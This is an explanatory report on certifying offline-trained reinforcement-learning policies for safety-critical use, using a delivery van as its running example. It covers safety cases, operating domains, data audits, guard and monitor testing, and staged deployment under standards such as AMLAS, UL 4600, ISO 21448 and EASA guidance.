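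Defenders can also certify a narrower claim. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only treatments that doctors have actually used and policies close to existing practice. For example, suppose the van's new policy fixes the usual action at only three decisions per trip and otherwise keeps the drivers' probabilities. About 73% of trips then match at those three decisions, and the Hoeffding margin for 10,000 trips falls from 46,000 to 1.7. Certified Safety Curation narrows the claim differently, by certifying only the training data.

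A small trial can supply some of the evidence that a log lacks. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) train CDT offline and then adjust only its target reward and target cost on the real system. Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), starts from a pair of targets known to be safe. After each set of trial episodes, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the cost of each untried pair with a margin of error. PLS tries only pairs predicted to be safe even after allowing for this margin. It first tries uncertain pairs that could reveal more safe ones, and later those that might earn the most reward.

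Wachi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every pair of targets tried keeps the expected cost within the limit. PLS met a cost limit of 20 on all nine simulated tasks in their main comparison, while CDT with the usual targets met it on seven. The proof assumes that the statistical model is right and that the starting pair is safe. Wachi and colleagues suggest choosing low targets to find a safe starting pair, but Haroon and Fleming's tests of CDT showed that a low target cost isn't always safe. A short trial also can't show that collisions are rarer than 1 in 10,000.

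When a policy only advises a person, researchers can test the two together without risk to patients. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), physicians examined six simulated sepsis patients and prescribed treatment. Some of the AI recommendations they received were safe and some were unsafe.

### What would settle it

Experiments cannot overturn the two-worlds argument or the counting arithmetic, but it is still unknown how often certificates fail when their assumptions are only roughly true. Researchers could measure this in a simulator by building 200 policies known to be unsafe, generating a separate log for each, and applying a test with a 5% error limit. If the test meets that limit, no more than about 10 unsafe policies should pass on average, and 16 or more should pass less than 5% of the time. The experiment would also need safe policies, because a test that rejects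 every policy would never certify an unsafe one. Repeating the experiment with missing actions, unrecorded factors and four-hour blocks would show which faults do the most harm.

For sepsis, researchers could publish the predicted mortality before a controlled trial and then compare it with the result. If the policy cut mortality from 16.4% to 8%, a trial with about 470 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall of one percentage point would take about 42,000 patients.

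## What evidence would justify deployment

A company can't establish from logged data alone that a policy collides on fewer than 1 in 10,000 trips, so it needs more evidence before deploying the policy. People disagree about what would be enough. Some want a measured failure rate, and others want a structured argument covering the system's data, training and operation. A third group would accept a learned policy only with an independently tested fallback.

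### Rates, arguments and fallbacks

A measured crash rate is direct evidence of how much harm a policy causes, so it matters more than how clean or well documented the policy's training log is. It also allows a comparison with human drivers. According to UL Standards & Engagement, which develops safety standards, a US bill called the BUILD America 250 Act would require manufacturers of automated commercial trucks to show that a truck with automated driving is at least as safe as one without it.

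Showing that the collision rate is below 1 in 10,000 trips requires about 30,000 collision-free trips. Fifty vans making ten trips a day would need 60 days to complete them, with an unproven policy in control throughout. The result would also apply only to that version of the policy and to the conditions of those 60 days.

Supporters of a structured argument want evidence that engineers can collect before anyone is at risk, such as brake tests and checks on the data. Writing the argument also helps engineers find gaps. A count of collision-free summer trips doesn't show whether anyone has considered ice, but engineers have to address ice to argue that a van is safe on winter routes. The US bill combines both ideas, because manufacturers would have to make their comparison in a safety case.

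However, an argument can be complete and still be wrong, even under UL 4600, a US standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. UL, which publishes the standard, states that it sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. The scope statement on the website of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor mainly audits whether a safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team assess its technical substance.

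The third group doubts that either approach can make a learned policy trustworthy by itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency partly shares this doubt in its concept paper on machine learning. It accepts that engineers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective, and provides for separate measures to address the remaining risk. At first, it will accept supervised learning only in components below the highest levels of criticality.

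A fallback can also greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the policy gets into danger on at most 1 trip in 100, and the guard misses at most 1 danger in 100. If the policy and guard fail independently, the van collides on at most 1 trip in 10,000. Testing the first figure takes about 300 trips without a dangerous situation, and testing the second takes about 300 staged dangers without a miss. But if the policy and guard learned from the same faulty log, they may fail together, and the collision rate could be as high as 1 trip in 100.

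These positions are compatible. The company can set out its claims in an argument, attach a measured number to each, and rely on a fallback where it can't reach the number by testing the policy alone.

### Safety cases and operating domains

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The delivery company's main claim might be that, on named routes and under stated conditions, its van has an average safety cost of at most 20 per trip and collides on at most 1 trip in 10,000. This claim would rest on narrower ones, for example that the log covers those conditions and that its labels are correct. For each claim, the company should name the evidence and a *defeater*, a finding that would make it withdraw the claim. Naming defeaters in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

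The stated conditions make up the *operating domain*, which engineers also call the operational design domain. For the van, it might include listed roads, speeds up to 50 km/h, loads up to 500 kg, dry or wet surfaces, and temperatures above 3 °C. The safety case does not cover conditions outside this domain.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft, explains why the declared domain, meaning the conditions a system is meant to handle, matters so much for learned systems. Engineers can't trace a learned system's output to a rule that someone wrote, as they can with ordinary software, so EASA instead checks that the output occurred within the declared domain.

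For an offline policy, the domain should also be no wider than the recorded data. Combinations of conditions need checking as well as individual ones, because a log may include wet roads, heavy loads and steep hills but no trip by a heavily loaded van on a steep, wet road.

### What current frameworks require

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, is one of the more detailed frameworks in its treatment of data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the work into six stages, from safety scoping to deployment. If a component fails verification, its developers may have to return to the data or even to the requirements. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a component that brakes for pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

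*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) lists the four properties that AMLAS requires of data: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. For the van, relevance would mean that the log comes from the same kind of vehicle and sensors, and accuracy would include correct cost labels. Balance refers to the mix of conditions in the log, and completeness to how much of the operating domain it covers.

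UL 4600 has similar requirements. Its scope, as given on GlobalSpec's website, includes the effects of inaccurate simulation models and of biased or incomplete data in both training and testing. Correct, complete and representative data are also central to EASA's concept of *learning assurance*. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

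ISO 21448 is the main standard on robustness for road vehicles. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022), which concerns hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken, such as a van braking too late on ice when all its parts work as designed. The standard distinguishes known from unknown scenarios, and its published contents list includes an evaluation of the remaining risk from unknown hazardous ones. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) considers ISO 21448 insufficient for highly automated vehicles and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap.

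EASA expects models to perform adequately on new operational data and to be robust in all foreseeable conditions. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, including measures against tampering with training data. Neither specifies how large a shift a policy must withstand, so the company has to choose a range of shifts and justify it.

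The world or the software may change after release. ISO 21448 has a clause on monitoring systems in operation and resolving problems that appear. EASA's framework includes data recording for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigations.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with planned software changes to medical devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the text of the guidance, FDA (2024), the manufacturer's plan should describe three things:

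- the intended modifications,
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them,
- their expected impact.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The law firm Ballard Spahr explains that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one. A similar plan for the van might allow retraining every three months, with the same tests and pass marks each time.

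Retraining may let a system's outputs bias its future inputs, a risk that Article 15 also addresses for systems that continue to learn. If the company retrains on trips driven by its first policy, the new data will contain no examples of manoeuvres that policy avoided, so the company can't use those data to check whether avoiding them was right.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 but were postponed by an amending regulation of 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026), and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products (Leaseurope, 2026).

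The first date would apply to a controller used as a safety component in a heating network. For road vehicles and aircraft, the Act applies through each sector's own rules. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for aviation on this basis.

### Where the frameworks assume supervised learning

In supervised learning, every example has a correct answer, so the error rate on held-out examples estimates the error rate in use if conditions stay the same. A driving log doesn't label the correct action in each state, and held-out trips show only what other drivers did. A company could therefore meet Article 10's requirements for test data and still know little about how its policy would drive.

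*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes AMLAS as guidance for offline supervised learning. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper covers supervised learning in depth, includes some objectives for unsupervised learning, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It also defines reinforcement learning as a strategy for cases where an agent can practise in an environment, a definition that doesn't fit a company with only logged data.

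EASA (2026) has since proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposed specifications for aviation so far cover only supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow.

According to its contents list (ISO, 2019), the 2019 version of ISO 21448 has an annex on the implications of "off-line training" and another on verifying perception systems. This suggests that it was written mainly for supervised tasks, such as recognising pedestrians. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists a corresponding part on machine learning in general. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe any technology, and the three parts of an FDA change plan could apply to a policy as well as to a classifier.

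Imrie and colleagues' AMLAS-RL adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. Because an online learner produces its own data, the method replaces fixed datasets with plans for training and testing. A separate verification team also writes a test plan, which the developers can't see while they build the system.

One example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal. It must succeed on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle on no more than 10% of missions.

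| Test | Trials | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, random starts | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification team, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification team, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both random tests but missed two of the three requirements in a targeted test that started it 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Without the targeted test, the vehicle would have moved to the deployment stage. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the teams should reconsider their training and test plans.

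The example also shows that a test can easily seem to prove more than it does. A success rate of 60.2% over 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 58%, so it doesn't show that the true rate is at least 60%. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission, but the teams checked only the average. The verification team also used a formal method, which checks a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle against written formulas. As printed, these formulas swap the codes for arrival and collision, so they would require a collision on at least 60% of missions. This is probably a misprint, since the published results make sense, but it shows why someone has to check the formulas too.

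Imrie and colleagues also assume that the simulator reproduces the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. Developers using offline learning usually can't assume this, so they need both AMLAS's original requirements for a fixed dataset and AMLAS-RL's independent tests of behaviour.

### A van trained on recorded and generated trips

Suppose the delivery company has trained a policy for the operating domain described above, using 40,000 recorded trips and 10,000 trips from a generator such as OASIS. The numbers that follow are based on the company's two main claims, an average cost of at most 20 and at most 1 collision in 10,000 trips, with 95% confidence for each test. None of the frameworks prescribes these numbers.

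The first supporting claim is about where the data came from and what it covers. Every record should show which van it came from, when and under what conditions it was collected, and whether it is real or generated. For generated records, the company also needs the generator's version and the recorded state it started from.

The company can then divide the operating domain into cells. Five road types, two surfaces, three load bands, four speed bands and three traffic levels give 360 cells. Each cell needs about 300 recorded passes to have a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a hazard that occurs once in 100 passes. Generated passes don't count, since the generator learned from the same log. Recording 108,000 passes is feasible because one trip goes through many cells, but rare combinations may still have too few. The company can't claim coverage for those cells, and has to record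 more trips or remove those conditions from the domain.

The log must also cover the actions the policy takes in each cell. An action that no driver took might cause a collision every time, so the log alone supports the collision claim only if the policy takes such actions on at most 1 trip in 10,000. To let the policy take them more often, the company would need track tests or a guard.

### Auditing the labels and the generated trips

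The company should audit the labels by comparing them with a source that doesn't depend on the sensors that produced them, such as repair bills or separate video. If a check of 300 randomly chosen trips labelled safe finds no errors, the company can be about 95% confident that at most 1% of all trips labelled safe are really unsafe.

A reward-seeking policy relies most on trips labelled both safe and fast, so these trips need their own audit. If the truly safe trips have a cost of 15 and the mislabelled ones 60, the average exceeds 20 once more than 11% are mislabelled. An audit of 26 trips that found no errors would rule out an error rate that high, though the company may prefer to check them all. If the errors share a cause, such as a faulty sensor, they would invalidate the claim even at a low rate, because correcting only the audited trips leaves the fault in the rest of the log.

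Generated trips also have to be physically possible, so the company should reject any generated stop that needs harder braking than the van achieved in brake tests.

A further test is to compare policies trained with and without the generated data. The company should set aside its test trips before it trains the generator, because otherwise the generated trips may contain near-copies of them. It can then train five policies on the mixed data and five on the recorded trips alone, with the same settings, and report each policy's cost separately.

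If all ten stay within the limit, the policy's safety doesn't depend on the generator. If only the five trained on mixed data do, its safety depends on the generator, as it did when BCQ-Lag learned from OASIS data. The company might still deploy the policy, but it would first need to find the manoeuvres that differ between the two groups and test them with a real van. If the van can't perform one of them safely, the generated data aren't sound.

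### Measuring cost across a range of shifts

The company needs to know how cost changes with the size of a shift, up to and somewhat beyond the edge of the operating domain. It could vary grip, load, brake force and sensor delay one at a time, testing four changed levels of each. With normal conditions, this makes 17 settings.

Testing the policy on 30,000 simulated trips in each of the 17 settings takes 510,000 trips, all of which must be free of collisions. The company doesn't need to make each test stricter to account for the number of settings, because the policy has to pass in all of them. A policy that is unsafe in any one setting has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 5% chance of passing overall. The company does need stricter tests when it picks the best of 50 candidate policies.

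Bounding the average cost takes far fewer trips. If costs average 14 with a standard deviation of 40, about 120 trips bring the upper bound down to 20. The company should also search for harmful combinations of changes and start some trips close to a hazard, as the verification team did in the AMLAS-RL example.

These results depend on how well the simulator matches the van. If 59 real stops on a given surface all end within the distance the simulator allows, the company can be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops on that surface will. If even one stop is longer, the company can no longer make that claim and has to correct the simulator and repeat the affected trips. If the cost exceeds the limit anywhere in the declared range, the company has to improve the policy or narrow the operating domain.

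### Testing the guard and the domain monitor

The guard needs separate tests, using actions proposed by other policies as well as the one it will supervise. One of these policies should deliberately steer towards danger, because a competent policy proposes too few unsafe actions to test the guard well. For each type of danger, such as a stopped lorry or a pedestrian stepping into the road, 300 staged cases without a miss would support a miss rate of at most 1%.

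The company then has to test the policy and the guard together, since an intervention can lead to states that neither produced alone. The claim that the guard provides independent protection fails if the tests reveal a danger that both miss or a warning that comes too late for the van to stop. A high intervention rate is also a bad sign. If the guard has to prevent an accident on 1 trip in 10, the policy doesn't meet the 1 in 100 rate that made the combined rate acceptable.

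A separate monitor has to detect when the van leaves its operating domain. Suppose 2% of winter trips meet ice and the monitor misses 1% of these. The van then drives on undetected ice on 1 trip in 5,000. If each of those trips ended in a collision, collisions on ice alone would be twice the permitted rate. To keep the contribution from ice to half the permitted rate, the monitor can miss at most 0.25% of icy trips, and showing that it meets this limit takes about 1,200 tests without a miss.

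Engineers can run many of these tests on a workbench by feeding the monitor recorded or simulated sensor readings. Keeping the vans in the depot when the forecast is below 3 °C would reduce the number of icy trips, so the monitor would not need to be as accurate.

Some changes, such as brake wear, may have no dedicated sensor, but the van can compare its actual deceleration with the expected value every time it brakes. The claim fails if the shift tests reveal a change that takes the cost over the limit and that the monitor can't detect early enough for the van to park or hand over to a driver.

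### From shadow running to full use

In *shadow running*, a human drives while the policy outputs actions that have no effect. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft includes "shadow operations" for gathering real-world data. EASA's three levels of AI also follow the staged deployment that most companies in the industry plan, from assisting a person to advanced automation. The van could go through three stages.

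| Stage | Who controls the van | Condition for moving on | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | A human driver | 30,000 trips without a dangerous proposal that the guard would have allowed | One such proposal, or a missed exit from the operating domain |
| Limited authority | The policy, with a safety driver on board | 30,000 trips without a collision or a takeover that prevented one | One such event, or a weekly average cost above 16 |
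| Full use | The policy alone, within the operating domain | None, because monitoring continues | A collision, a weekly average cost above 16, or conditions beyond the tested range |

The cost threshold triggers a warning before the van reaches its limit of 20. With 3,500 trips a week, an expected cost of 14 per trip and a standard deviation of 40, chance alone would rarely move the weekly average more than 2 away from 14.

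Each stage requires different evidence. The log and its audits are enough to begin shadow running, because the policy can't yet harm anyone. But shadow running can't show what would happen after the policy's mistakes, because the human driver never makes them. Before the policy controls a van, the company also needs the simulated trips, the track tests, and the separate tests of the guard and monitor. Only the trips under limited authority measure how the complete system drives on real roads, so the company needs them before it removes the safety driver.

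The policy could start at 30 km/h on a few routes, but only trips under the full range of conditions should count towards the 30,000.

The company also has to choose its stopping rule before the trial starts. One collision in 47,000 trips would support the same claim as none in 30,000, so after one collision the company may be tempted to extend the trial to 47,000. But a policy that averages one collision per 10,000 trips has a 5% chance of passing at 30,000 and a further 2.6% chance of passing after the extension, which raises the real error rate from 5% to 7.6%.

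If the company changes the policy after a collision, the earlier trips no longer count as direct evidence about the new policy. A change plan like the FDA's could specify in advance which tests to repeat after a small modification, but a retrained policy can behave differently anywhere in the domain, so by default the company should repeat all the tests and restart the count of trips.

The company also needs trips in each seasonal condition. If the 60 days of limited authority fall in a dry summer, full use should initially exclude wet roads, even though the simulated tests covered them. The company can add wet roads after repeating the stage in the rain with a safety driver.
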